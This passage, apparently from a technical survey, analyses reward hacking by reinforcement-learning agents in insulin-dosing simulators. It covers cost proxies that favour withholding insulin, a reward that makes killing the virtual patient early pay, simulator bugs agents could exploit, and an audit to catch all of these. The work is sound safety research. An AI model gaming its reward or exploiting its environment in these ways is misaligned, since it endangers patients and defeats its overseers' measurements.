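The designer would therefore need a proxy for ketoacidosis, and the agent might exploit that too. For example, the reward could include a penalty for every four hours without insulin, since ketones can appear within that time when a pump fails. An agent could avoid the penalty by giving a trace of insulin every three hours.

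### A lower insulin price

The $0.32 is a 2020 figure, and an experimenter using the pair in 2026 should replace it with the price their patient pays. The table shows how the results change at lower prices. The last column gives the charge per ketoacidosis episode above which the full dose is the cheapest of the three plans.

| Price per unit | Insulin for the price of one visit | Ketoacidosis charge needed |
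|---|---|---|
| $0.32 | 4,219 units | $3,686 |
| $0.16 | 8,438 units | $2,518 |
| $0.08 | 16,875 units | $1,934 |
| $0.03 | 45,000 units | $1,569 |

If low glucose is the only health event that costs money, lowering the price of insulin doesn't change which plan is cheapest, because giving no insulin still costs least at any price above zero. If ketoacidosis also carries a charge, cheaper insulin reduces the charge needed to favor the full dose over the half dose. In this example, that charge never falls below $1,350, because the full dose leads to one visit a year for low glucose and the half dose leads to none.

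A lower insulin price could also reverse Pan and colleagues' finding that the larger networks cost more. Suppose a larger network gives 5 extra units a day and prevents one visit every three years, or one visit per 5,475 extra units. At $0.32 a unit, the extra insulin costs $1,752, and preventing the visit saves $1,350. At $0.16, the insulin costs $876 and the saving is the same. The larger network becomes cheaper below about $0.25 a unit. Calculating this threshold for the real networks requires the amount of extra insulin and the number of visits prevented, but Pan and colleagues don't report either.

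### How cost can pass for a measure of health

It may seem strange to use the cost of insulin as a proxy for health, since patients need insulin to live. Laidlaw and colleagues justify it with a formal definition. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward across the situations and doses that a trusted base policy produces:

r = E[ (proxy − mean proxy)/σ_proxy × (true − mean true)/σ_true ] > 0

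Here E is the average over the base policy's behavior, with later steps discounted, and each σ is a standard deviation. For glucose, the base policy is a neural network that imitates a PID controller.

A PID controller gives more insulin when glucose is high, so the steps with the most expensive doses also tend to be the riskiest. Suppose the controller spends equal time at 110, 180 and 250 mg/dL and gives 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20 units per step. Kovatchev's risk at these levels is about 0, 7.7 and 22.4. The correlation between insulin cost and risk is then 0.93, and so is the correlation between the two rewards, which are the negatives of cost and risk.

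The correlation is high because glucose determines the dose, so it doesn't predict what would happen if the agent gave less insulin. An agent that cuts insulin lowers the cost at every step, but glucose rises and the correlation no longer holds. Even under the base policy, the correlation depends on how rare lows are. If the controller spent as much time at 50 mg/dL with the pump off as at each of the other levels, the correlation would drop to 0.12, because those steps would be risky and cost nothing. Adding a hospital charge for lows would raise it again.

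Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on a proxy correlated with the true reward earns less true reward than the base policy. This sets a clear threshold but doesn't help decide which reward is the true one. Correlation is symmetric, so if cost is a valid proxy for risk, risk is an equally valid proxy for cost. If cost is the true reward, a policy trained to lower risk is reward hacking when it costs more than the base policy. The same applies with cost and risk swapped.

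Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect most faulty proxies to give bad behaviour more reward than it deserves. The treatment-cost reward is unusual because it also gives good behaviour too little. At 112 mg/dL, Kovatchev's risk is practically zero, but the basal insulin that keeps the patient there still costs money. A designer who looked only for bad behaviour with a high reward would miss this second error.

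### Which reward is the true one

Neither direction is wrong by definition. The disagreement is about which reward represents what a patient would want.

Pan and colleagues support their choice with two 2019 articles, one by Herkert and colleagues on patients who use less insulin than they need because of its cost, and one by Fralick and Kesselheim on insulin rationing in the United States. These articles are good evidence that price affects treatment. Leaving price out of the reward can also damage health. Suppose a patient needs 40 units a day but can afford only $10 a day, which buys about 31 units. If the agent doses for health alone, the insulin the patient can afford for a month runs out after 23 days, leaving none for the last week.

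Rationing is weaker evidence that patients want to minimize cost. A patient who skips doses because they can't pay would presumably take the insulin if they could afford it. Money limits what they can do, and their goal may still be good health. The reward for such a patient would be to

minimize health risk, subject to $0.32 × U ≤ B

where B is what they can spend. With a budget of $10 a day, the agent would try to get the best possible glucose control out of 31 units. An agent that minimizes Pan and colleagues' cost would try to use fewer units, even when the patient had money left.

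Some patients may be willing to trade a little safety for savings even when they can afford the full dose. A weighted sum covers this case:

health risk + λ × cost

where λ (lambda) is the amount of average risk the patient would accept to save a dollar a day. In the three-plan example, with ketoacidosis at $1,350, the half dose saves $6.40 a day. If its average Magni risk is 17.6, the value at 250 mg/dL, and the full dose's is 6.5, the patient would choose the half dose only if λ were above 1.7. Under this reward, risk alone and cost alone are both misweighted proxies.

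A useful way to test a proposed true reward is to work out which policy maximizes it. If only low blood glucose incurs a hospital charge, the cheapest policy is to give no insulin, which no patient would want, however poor. A cost formula that included ketoacidosis, long-term complications and death would be a much stronger candidate, but minimizing it would also lead to treatment closer to the treatment that minimizes a health-risk score.

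Health risk is therefore the better true reward for most experiments, even though it is only a proxy for health. A policy that saves money by leaving a patient at 400 mg/dL has clearly failed. Many patients and doctors would accept a higher price for safer glucose levels, so a policy that raises costs to achieve them is misaligned only under particular assumptions about what the patient can afford.

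Patients could also help decide how to weigh health against cost. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, point out that reinforcement learning for insulin dosing has had no way to include patients' expertise and preferences. Their method, PAINT, learns a reward from annotations on past patient records and then a dosing policy from those records. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also use preferences, but they generate them from the health-risk score with some random error, so their experiment can't show whether real patients would put health before cost. To learn this from annotations, researchers would have to show patients the price of each day's insulin along with the glucose record.

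## Training on the proxy and measuring the loss

Whichever glucose reward counts as the true one, an experiment on reward hacking follows the same steps:

1. The experimenters fix the proxy and the true reward before training starts.
2. They train an agent that receives only the proxy.
3. They run the finished policy and score it with both rewards.
4. They repeat this with agents of different capacity, for example with larger neural networks.
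5. They repeat each training run with several random seeds, which change the chance events during training.

Scoring an agent with both the proxy and true rewards distinguishes reward hacking from failed training. Experimenters also need a baseline for the true reward. Pan and colleagues compare large networks with small ones, and Laidlaw and colleagues compare a trained agent with a trusted controller.

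### Larger networks and costlier treatment

For the glucose task, Pan and colleagues used soft actor-critic to train agents on health risk and scored them by the expected cost of treatment. They took most settings from existing code and varied the width and depth of the networks, keeping the actor and critic the same size. Depending on the environment, their largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as their smallest.

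As the networks grew, the health-risk score improved and the treatment became more expensive. Of the five proxies that lowered the true reward, glucose was the only one without a phase transition, a sudden change in behaviour at a certain capacity. In the traffic task, for example, the behaviour switched from merging to blocking the ramp. The glucose agents changed gradually, so an experimenter who had tested a few network sizes could have predicted the trend, but could also have overlooked it because no single policy looks broken.

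In the glucose simulator, Pan and colleagues tested only one measure of capacity, network size. They tested three others in other environments: training length in the Atari game, action precision in traffic and observation quality in the epidemic. In the Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Better observations would be an obvious next test for glucose, since Fox and colleagues' oracle agent had a much lower risk score than the agent that had only sensor data. If the oracle also used more insulin, its treatment might cost more.

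### More insulin and fewer lows

Pan and colleagues say that the larger networks reduced hypoglycaemic risk while giving more insulin. This is surprising, because insulin causes hypoglycaemia. Better timing could explain it. An agent that gives more insulin straight after a meal and less later can use more in total and still cause fewer lows.

The risk score may instead have improved because highs became less common. The score probably covers high glucose as well as low, so it can fall even if lows become more common. The table shows an invented example using Magni risk.

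| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 250 mg/dL | 30% | 10% |
| Time at 140 mg/dL | 69% | 87% |
| Time at 60 mg/dL | 1% | 3% |
| Risk from high glucose | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Risk from low glucose | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Total risk | 5.7 | 2.9 |

The larger network halves the total risk, but its patient spends 43 minutes a day at 60 mg/dL instead of 14.

Treatment can become more expensive under either explanation. The patient may pay for extra insulin but have fewer lows and hospital visits. If lows become more frequent instead, the patient pays more for both insulin and hospital visits, and the benefit is less time with high glucose.

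Pan and colleagues plot the glucose rewards but give no figures for insulin use or time in hypoglycaemia. So far, the evidence supports the claim that larger networks lowered the overall risk score, but not the claim that they reduced hypoglycaemia. Reporting the low-glucose and high-glucose parts of the risk score separately for each network size would show whether they did.

### Correlation and anomaly detection

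Pan and colleagues also checked whether reward hacking occurred only when the proxy was a poor match for the true reward. They measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs, once for a policy from the first 1% of training and once for the policy with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower after training but generally still high. It was negative only in the highway task where the proxy used speed in place of commuting time, so it was not negative in the glucose task.

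A positive correlation under one policy doesn't rule out a higher cost under another. If two policies face the same meals, the one that gives more insulin may have the lower risk and the higher cost.

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, Polynomaly, for detecting problematic policies when nobody can observe the true reward. A detector receives a trusted policy and classifies another policy as acceptable or problematic. Their detectors compare the actions that the two policies would take in the same situations. Every detector they tabulate performed close to chance on at least one task.

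The benchmark has 74 policies from the traffic and epidemic environments and none from glucose. Glucose policies would be hard to add because a gradual decline offers no obvious line between acceptable and problematic policies. A detector for insulin dosing would also need to compare glucose levels, not just doses, because small shortfalls in insulin add up over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues plot two glucose policies that choose similar doses, with one tending to give slightly less insulin, but lead to very different glucose levels.

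### Hacking as a fall below a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall below the base policy's true reward after training on a correlated proxy. The formal version starts from the occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy π visits each state s and takes each action a there:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γ^t · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ]

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. γ is the discount factor, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. The average reward of a policy is then

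J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) · R(s, a)

where the sum covers every combination of state and action. The correlation r is an average of this kind under the base policy, and a policy π trained on the proxy is reward hacking if

J(π, R_true) < J(π_base, R_true)

Laidlaw and colleagues call the proxy itself hackable if a policy that maximizes it falls below the base policy in this way.

The correlation r weights each situation by how often the base policy encounters it. If the base policy never lets glucose reach 600 mg/dL, the rewards at 600 have no effect on r. A proxy can therefore have a high correlation and still be completely wrong at that level, and training may lead the agent there.

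The two conditions exclude different cases. An agent rewarded for making the patient ill would do great harm, but its reward is negatively correlated with health, so that reward was never a proxy for health. An agent that does only slightly better than the base policy, when it could have done much better, is disappointing but is not reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast their definition with a 2022 proposal by Skalse and colleagues. Under that proposal, a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, which is true of hardly any practical reward.

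Designers of real applications can only estimate r, because calculating it exactly requires knowing the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make this point in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and add that no principled method exists for choosing the value of r. They chose r = 0.9 for glucose because it gave their training method the best worst-case result, not because they measured that correlation. They also object to relying on one fixed proxy, since designers often derive proxies from noisy or limited data.

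Pan and colleagues' glucose result counts as hacking under this definition if the reference policy is one of their small networks, because the larger networks' treatment costs more. It might not count if the reference is a controller that already uses a lot of insulin.

### The loss from training on cost

Laidlaw and colleagues trained their glucose agents on treatment cost and scored them by health risk. They used proximal policy optimization and a recurrent network with three layers of 64 units. Each agent started as a copy of the base policy, a network that imitates a PID controller, so its initial dosing was reasonable and the true reward could fall only if training on the proxy changed that behaviour. Training lasted 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, or about 475 simulated years at five minutes a step.

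The base policy had a total true reward of −72.6 thousand. Training on cost lowered this to −599.0 thousand, the median of five seeds. Agents trained directly on health risk reached −43.4 thousand. Training on cost therefore lowered the true reward by 18 times as much as training on health risk raised it. The same ratio was about 41 in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic environment and 1.8 in their epidemic environment.

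Laidlaw and colleagues treat the score from training on the true reward as an upper bound on performance. It is a useful benchmark, but other methods can exceed it because training doesn't always find the best policy. In their tomato-watering gridworld, agents trained on the true reward scored 8.54, while agents trained on the proxy with a penalty for straying from the base policy scored 9.17.

### Converting the totals to glucose levels

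We can infer little about a patient from a total of −599.0 thousand until we know the risk index, the length of a run and whether the total is discounted.

Liu, Sun and Zheng reuse the pair and label the true reward "magni_bg", which suggests that it is Magni risk. They describe the proxy as expected patient cost, which fits Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' account better than that of Laidlaw and colleagues, who describe the proxy as the cost of insulin.

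The totals must be undiscounted sums over a run. With γ at 0.99, the discount weights on all future steps add up to 100, so a discounted total of −599,000 would require an average risk of 5,990. Magni risk is only about 400 at 10 mg/dL and 190 at 1,000 mg/dL.

The length of a run is less certain. Fox and colleagues, who built the environment, trained on runs of 20 days, or 5,760 five-minute steps. Assuming the same length here gives the agents trained on health risk a plausible average risk of 7.5, close to the median of 6.50 for Fox and colleagues' agent. Ten-day runs would give the agents trained on cost an average risk of 208, which is higher than the risk at 1,000 mg/dL, the glucose level at which Fox and colleagues' simulation ends a run.

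The table converts the totals assuming that runs last 20 days and include no penalty for ending early. The last column gives the constant high glucose level that would produce the same risk.

| Policy | Total reward (thousands) | Standard deviation across seeds | Average risk per step | Equivalent constant glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 228 mg/dL |
| Trained on cost | −599.0 | 1.6 | 104.0 | 590 mg/dL |
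| Trained on health risk | −43.4 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 204 mg/dL |

A constant glucose of 35 mg/dL would also give a risk of 104, but an agent trained to save money on insulin has no incentive to push glucose that low.

The equivalents for the base policy and the agents trained on health risk are not their average glucose, because a patient with mostly normal readings, some highs after meals and a few lows could have the same average risk. For the cost-trained agents, 590 mg/dL is a better guide to average glucose, because Magni risk rises almost in a straight line at high glucose. A patient who spent half the time at 400 mg/dL and half at 780 would average 590 and have an average risk of 102.

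The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumptions. Kovatchev's index would give about 620 mg/dL, and 30-day runs with Magni risk would give about 450 mg/dL. These levels are far above the 180 mg/dL limit, and a real patient would need emergency treatment long before the run ended.

If the agents gave little or no insulin, one would expect a level near 590. This could also explain why the five seeds differ so little, since agents that withhold insulin would all reach about the same level. The insulin doses from those runs would show whether this happened.

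### Seeds, settings and the chosen pair

Five seeds are enough to show that this proxy fails in this environment, because the loss of 526 thousand is more than 300 times the standard deviation. But all five runs use the same simulator, base policy, reward pair and learning algorithm. More seeds would make the estimate more precise but would not show whether the result holds for another simulator or proxy.

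Five seeds are much weaker evidence that a training method is safe. If one training run in ten produced a dangerous policy, there would be a 59% chance of seeing none in five runs. An agent can also have a good average risk despite rare disasters, as some of Fox and colleagues' agents did, so the good average for agents trained on health risk doesn't establish that they are safe.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned the training settings mainly so that the agent would optimize the proxy well and reward hacking would occur. This is reasonable for a study of remedies, which needs a reliable failure to correct, but the experiment can't be used to estimate how often hacking would happen with settings not chosen for that purpose.

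The choice of proxy and true reward also limits the conclusions. If only low glucose incurs a hospital cost, a designer can reject the cost reward without training anything. Pan and colleagues instead trained on health risk and scored by cost. The result is harder to predict, so their experiment is more informative about the effect of capacity, although the harm is less clear.

The choice of base policy matters most when the loss is small. The cost-trained agents would do worse than any reasonable controller. But a policy with an average risk of 10 would do better than Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy, at 12.6, and worse than Fox and colleagues' PID controller, whose median was 8.86. If both controllers got those scores on the same patients, the policy would count as an improvement over Laidlaw's base policy but as reward hacking relative to Fox's PID controller.

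## Finding out whether an agent exploits the simulator

An agent can earn a high score by controlling glucose well, by satisfying a flawed reward, or by exploiting a fault in the simulator. A table of results may not show which of these happened. In the clearest example, Fox and colleagues noticed that their reward could make killing the patient early worthwhile for the agent.

### Why an early death can pay

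The agent loses points equal to the Magni risk at every step until glucose leaves the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL, which ends the run. A fatal overdose therefore gives the agent a better total score if it loses fewer points than keeping the patient alive would.

If the risk is ρ at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the total reward is

−ρ × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = −100ρ

The closed-loop agent had a median risk of 6.50, which gives a total of about −650. A patient who stays at 400 mg/dL has a risk of 56.3 and a total of −5,630.

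If the agent overdoses a patient who is at 140 mg/dL, and glucose falls by 5 mg/dL every five minutes, it reaches 10 mg/dL after 26 steps. That rate is roughly what Kovatchev and colleagues found when a pump jammed in a patient with very high insulin sensitivity. The discounted risk over those steps adds up to about 1,380, half of it from the last three readings.

| Outcome | Total without a penalty | Total with a penalty of 100,000 |
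|---|---|---|
| Good control, average risk 6.5 | −650 | −650 |
| Glucose stays at 400 mg/dL | −5,630 | −5,630 |
| Glucose falls to 10 mg/dL and the run ends | −1,380 | −78,400 |

Without the penalty, a fatal overdose scores worse than good control but much better than leaving the patient's glucose at 400 mg/dL. Overdosing earns a higher return whenever the agent's expected average risk would otherwise be above about 14. An untrained agent's expected risk can easily be that high, so it may discover the overdose before it learns to dose properly. This fits Fox and colleagues' finding that the penalty was crucial for agents trained from scratch and unnecessary for agents that began with a trained network.

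The incentive also grows once glucose is low. The agent is penalized about 2,770 for two hours at 30 mg/dL before the patient recovers, but less than half that for a fall from 30 to 10 mg/dL in four steps.

The penalty removes the incentive because it exceeds the total risk in any future where the patient survives. Discounting doesn't restore the incentive. It reduces the penalty for a death one day away to about 5,500 in today's total, but it also reduces the risks that the death would avoid by the same factor.

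### Why fine-tuning used a bonus

A penalty this large makes training less stable. The critic must predict totals of a few hundred in most situations and close to 100,000 in a few, so a single fatal run can change its estimates sharply. Fox and colleagues report that replacing the penalty with the bonus of 100 per step during fine-tuning made the agent's returns more consistent, which made the policy updates more consistent too.

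Over an indefinite run, the bonus adds 10,000 to the total, so good control scores about 9,350. The patient who dies after 26 steps receives only about 2,380 in bonuses, for a total of 1,000. All patients who survive get the same addition, so the bonus doesn't change the ranking of non-fatal policies.

Fine-tuning still carried some risk. Agents transferred to a new patient had no catastrophic failures before fine-tuning, but failed in 0.5% of runs after five rounds and in 0.22% by the end. Fox and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have taught them to dose too aggressively. A weaker deterrent could also have contributed, and testing the same agents with the penalty restored would show whether it did.

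### The same incentive in other set-ups

Simglucose's default reward, the drop in risk since the previous step, can also favor ending a run with low glucose over keeping glucose high. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023) reports that the original package ends a run when glucose goes below 70 or above 350 mg/dL. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that holds a patient at 200 mg/dL indefinitely gets the starting risk minus 11.6, Kovatchev's risk at 200. An agent that quickly takes the patient just below 70 ends the run with a higher return, the starting risk minus about 8.

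Ecosyste.ms' *jxx123/simglucose issues and pull requests* lists an open issue titled "The reward function encourages short episodes", so at least one user seems to have noticed this.

The UMass tutorial also combines a reward that is never positive with a rule that ends runs early. Separately, its printed reward formula subtracts 0.83 points at 180 mg/dL but less than a millionth of a point at 50 mg/dL, so an agent trained on it would have almost no incentive to avoid low glucose. The formula may be missing an exponent, since raising the distance from target to the fifth power would make the penalty at 50 mg/dL 9.8 points.

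### Separating a reward fault from a simulator fault

Scoring a finished policy with the true reward exposes a flawed proxy reward but not a fault in the simulator, because the true reward is calculated from the same simulated glucose. To find a simulator fault, the experimenter has to change the suspect part of the simulation and run the policy again.

| Explanation for a high proxy score | True reward in the original simulator | After correcting the simulator |
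|---|---|---|
| Good control | High | Both rewards stay high |
| Flawed reward | Low | The gap between the rewards remains |
| Simulator fault | High | Both rewards fall |

Both the reward and the simulator can contribute to a real failure. Laidlaw and colleagues' cost-trained agents had a flawed reward that favored withholding insulin. But their very low true reward also depended on virtual patients surviving at an average glucose of roughly 590 mg/dL. The UMass rule would have ended those runs at 350 mg/dL, so the measured loss would have been different even with the same reward and doses.

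### Documented faults in simglucose

The best-documented fault is a unit error in the meal model. Lightrun's *Units in the Meal Absoption Model*, a copy of a bug report, describes code that added the stomach's contents in milligrams to the latest meal in grams. A 75-gram meal on an empty stomach therefore counted as 75 milligrams. The simulated stomach is supposed to empty more slowly when it holds only part of the meal. Because the code recorded the meal at a thousandth of its size, the stomach would have counted as full, and emptied at its maximum rate, until nearly all the food had left.

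The user who found the error compared the simulated absorption curve with a published one and found that the shapes matched well only after converting grams to milligrams. Xie confirmed the bug in May 2022. Fox and colleagues published their results in 2020, so their agents probably trained on the faulty curve unless the researchers had corrected it. An agent trained on meals that are absorbed this fast could give insulin too early for a patient who digests normally.

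Another fault made every episode alike. Lightrun's *Environment creates the same scenario between resets* reports that one virtual adult's first reading was 126.6 mg/dL after every reset, even when the user changed the random seed. Before Xie fixed this in December 2020, an agent could have done well by memorizing one day's meals, without learning to recognize a meal.

Ecosyste.ms also lists open reports of an insulin unit error, an incorrect risk index, and carbohydrate and insulin records that change with the sensor's sampling interval. These are users' claims and may be mistaken. The sampling report is worth checking before any experiment that penalizes insulin use, because switching sensors could then change the penalty for identical treatment.

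### Possible openings

Other features of the simulation could reward bad control, although the evidence that agents have used them is weaker or absent.

Fox and colleagues define risk as a function of the sensor reading, which is clipped to 40–400 mg/dL. If their code does the same, every glucose level below 40 gets the same penalty of 84 points a step, and the total penalty for the fatal fall is about 770 instead of 1,380. Without a termination penalty, the fall would then score better than continuing for any agent whose expected average risk was above 7.7. The PID controller's median risk was 8.86. Laidlaw and colleagues' code seems to use actual glucose, because their cost-trained agents' average risk, about 104 assuming 20-day runs, is higher than any clipped reading allows.

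The 2008 model leaves out the increase in insulin action at low glucose, so an agent's dose may cause a shallower low in the simulator than it would in a person. The model also leaves out glucagon, which would shorten lows, so the two omissions affect the agent's score in opposite directions.

Fox and colleagues' dose cap allows implausible doses. An agent that chose the maximum for an hour would deliver about 43 hours' worth of basal insulin. Zone-MPC's limit on active insulin would prevent this.

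Dosing ahead of a regular lunch can be good treatment, because real people have habits. It becomes an exploit when the agent relies on a meal schedule that no person would keep.

**Numerical error.** The simulator solves its equations in small time steps, and a large, sudden dose could make the solution inaccurate. An agent could not tell whether a glucose level came from the simulated physiology or from solver error.

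### How the time step in training data affects safety

A fault in the training data can mislead an agent in the same way as a fault in the simulator. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examines offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from records of past treatment without trying doses of its own. Clinicians measure and treat at irregular times, so researchers often resample the records by averaging them into fixed intervals. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies, of which 43 used resampled data and 45 tested their agents only on historical records.

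Binning can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 10:10 and raises the insulin at 10:24. With two-hour bins, the usual method pairs the insulin given between 10 and 12 with the average glucose between 8 and 10. That average excludes the 10:10 reading, so the high glucose appears to follow the extra insulin. In the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients, this happened to more than 70% of the paired readings and insulin changes. Averages also hide lows. An hour at 50 mg/dL and three hours at 130 mg/dL average 110 mg/dL, which is in range.

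Frost and colleagues then ran a trial in a modified version of simglucose. A partly trained agent played the clinician, choosing an insulin rate that stayed fixed for a random period between 10 minutes and two hours. They used 18 virtual patients for training, six for validation and six for testing. From 10 million steps of treatment they made four sets of records:

- The unprocessed set kept the true length of each decision.
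- The interpolated set treated every 10 minutes as a separate decision.
- Two binned sets averaged the data over two or four hours.

They trained each of three offline algorithms 50 times on each set and tested the agents in the simulator with irregular decision times. One algorithm copied the clinician, and the other two were designed to improve on the clinician's decisions.

The two improving algorithms did best on unprocessed data, where they clearly beat the clinician. Performance fell as the bins widened, and every agent trained on four-hour bins did worse than the clinician whose records it had learned from. Resampling reduced performance by up to 60%. Only training on unprocessed data consistently improved both time in range and the share of runs that ended below 10 or above 600 mg/dL.

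The 10-minute records hid no lows, but agents trained on them learned to act as if they could correct each dose 10 minutes later, even though the next decision might be two hours away. At the maximum rate of 0.5 units a minute, a two-hour infusion delivers 60 units, more than a full day's insulin for 24 of the 30 patients in Fox and colleagues' list.

The standard test on historical records didn't reveal the damage from binning because it used the same binned data. It predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved in the simulator. On unprocessed data, its predictions were reasonably accurate.

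The size of the effect may differ in hospitals, because Frost and colleagues chose decision times at random, while a clinician usually acts sooner when a patient is getting worse. They also describe their reward as based on the Magni index, but the printed constants are Kovatchev's. This discrepancy would change which policies count as good, but it wouldn't explain the differences between datasets, because all the agents had the same reward.

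### An audit for a trained policy

The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort. For every check except replaying fixed doses, the experimenter should also run a PID controller through the same change, because some changes make glucose harder for any controller to manage. The 4% limit comes from the consensus targets, and the other thresholds are working suggestions.

| Check | Pass criterion |
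|---|---|
| Plot glucose, insulin and meals for the best, median and worst runs | Large doses follow a meal or high glucose, or precede a meal the agent could reasonably predict; glucose does not settle near a sensor or stopping limit |
| Remove the stopping rule and score the full planned run | The agent still has lower risk than PID, and no policy moves up the ranking by ending runs early |
| Randomize meal times and sizes, and skip some meals | The agent still has lower risk than PID, with less than 4% of time below 70 mg/dL |
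| Change the sensor, then remove its noise | The agent keeps its advantage with the new sensor, and its risk does not rise without noise |
| Halve the solver's time step and replay the same doses | Glucose changes by less than 1 mg/dL at every point |
| Rerun in another simulator version | The agent still has lower risk than PID tuned for the same patients, with less than 4% of time below 70 mg/dL |

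The plots should show actual glucose next to the sensor reading. An agent that keeps a patient at 900 mg/dL produces a flat sensor trace at 400, which could be mistaken for a stuck sensor.

Removing the stopping rule catches agents that look good because their runs are short. If the equations stop giving meaningful glucose levels, the experimenter can assign the worst allowed risk to each remaining step. An experimenter needs about 3,000 runs without a death to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 is fatal.

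The most informative meal test is to skip lunch. An agent that has memorized the meal schedule will give insulin anyway, and the glucose trace will show a low in the early afternoon. The starting glucose should also vary, because the original simglucose began every episode at 150 mg/dL, according to *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*.

The sensor and pump are settings in both simglucose and GluCoEnv, so they are easy to swap. Removing sensor noise takes a small edit to the code. If glucose control gets worse without the noise, the agent has probably learned to depend on the pattern of the sensor's errors.

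The solver check uses recorded doses because a live agent would react to tiny differences in glucose and could amplify them. Only the solver's time step should change. If the experimenter also lengthened the time between decisions from 5 to 10 minutes, an agent that outputs insulin units per decision would deliver half as much insulin an hour, and the result would not measure numerical error.

The last check takes the most work because simglucose still implements the 2008 model, and Ecosyste.ms lists a request to upgrade it to the 2013 version as still open. The latest UVA/Padova version, which Kashani and colleagues used, is a demanding test because it varies insulin sensitivity within and between days. An agent that fails there may have exploited the older equations, or it may be failing on new patients. To find out which, the experimenter can keep the original patients and add the newer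 features one at a time, starting with the stronger effect of insulin at low glucose.

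## Testing controllers across virtual patients

A controller that passes every check on one virtual patient may fail on another. The 30 patients in simglucose differ so much that a dose can barely change one patient's glucose but endanger another patient.

### How the patients differ

The table gives the range for each age group, with some averages in brackets. The weights come from *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which reuses the simglucose patients. The other figures come from Fox and colleagues' list of patients.

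| Group | Age | Weight (kg) | Insulin per day (units) | Fall in glucose per unit (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 7–12 | 23.7–45.5 (35.9) | 16.0–40.9 (22.8) | 44–112 |
| Adolescents | 14–19 | 37.9–68.7 (47.7) | 24.1–63.4 (40.6) | 28–75 |
| Adults | 26–68 | 63.0–111.1 (86.1) | 33.8–68.3 (54.5) | 26–53 |

Age group is only a rough guide to dose because insulin needs overlap between groups. Child 005, for example, needs 41 units a day, while adult 004 needs 34.

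Of the 30 virtual patients, child 003 needs the least insulin and adult 005 needs the most. The basal rates below assume that basal insulin makes up 30% of the daily total, the share reported in a study of pump users that Fox and colleagues cite.

| | Child 003 | Adult 005 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 8 | 52 |
| Insulin per day | 16.0 units | 68.3 units |
| Estimated basal rate | 0.20 units an hour | 0.85 units an hour |
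| Bolus for a 60-gram meal | 1.9 units | 8.2 units |
| Fall in glucose per unit | 112 mg/dL | 26 mg/dL |
| Glucose after 1.5 units, starting at 200 mg/dL | 31 mg/dL | 160 mg/dL |

The same 1.5 units leaves the adult well in range and gives the child a life-threatening low. The last row is estimated from the correction factors, not simulated. Fox and colleagues calculate each patient's carbohydrate ratio and correction factor by dividing 500 and 1,800, respectively, by daily insulin, so these figures can't reflect other differences, such as how fast a patient absorbs a meal. Their agents' dose limits scale with basal rate, which removes some of the difference between patients before training starts.

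### Starting from another patient's agent

The most direct strategy is to train one agent per patient. Fox and colleagues' main agents each learned from about 6,000 simulated days with a single patient, more than anyone could collect from a real person. They therefore also tried transfer, taking the agents trained on one child, one adolescent and one adult and fine-tuning each separately on every other patient in the same age group.

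| Controller | Training data from the new patient | Median Magni risk |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred agent, no fine-tuning | None | 10.31 |
| Transferred agent, 10 rounds | 200 days | 7.95 |
| Transferred agent, 50 rounds | 1,000 days | 6.83 |
| Agent trained from scratch | 6,000 days | 6.50 |
| PID, tuned to each patient | Not comparable | 8.86 |

The transferred agent had lower risk than PID's median in just over 40% of runs without any data from the new patient, and in about 60% after 200 days of fine-tuning. Most of the benefit of fine-tuning therefore came in the first 200 days. After 1,000 days, the transferred agent's median risk was close to that of an agent trained from scratch on six times as much data.

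The transferred agents also had no catastrophic failures before fine-tuning, while agents trained from scratch failed in more than 17% of runs at every point in their first 50 rounds. Fine-tuning introduced a few failures, so a designer with little data might do better to use the transferred agent as is than to fine-tune it briefly.

Transfer mattered most for adolescent 002. Agents trained from scratch on this patient reliably learned to give no insulin, and glucose was above 180 mg/dL 97% of the time. Fox and colleagues trace this to the penalty for ending a run above 1,000 mg/dL. Adolescent 002 is the only one of the 30 virtual patients who stays below that level for ten days without insulin, so giving none avoided the penalty, and the agents soon stopped trying other doses. An agent first trained on another adolescent already gave reasonable doses, and fine-tuning it on adolescent 002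 cut time above 180 mg/dL to 39%.

The same quirk affects experiments on reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues' cost reward favours withholding insulin. An agent could give adolescent 002 no insulin, and the patient's glucose would never reach 1,000 mg/dL. With any of the other 29 patients, the agent would have to give enough insulin to stay below that level if reaching it ended the run with a large penalty, so the measured loss would be different. A result from one patient can prove that a proxy is hackable without showing how much the others would lose. Anyone who reruns Pan and colleagues' or Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments should check which patient the configuration loads, then repeat the run with at least one patient from each age group.

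### Choosing which patient to start from

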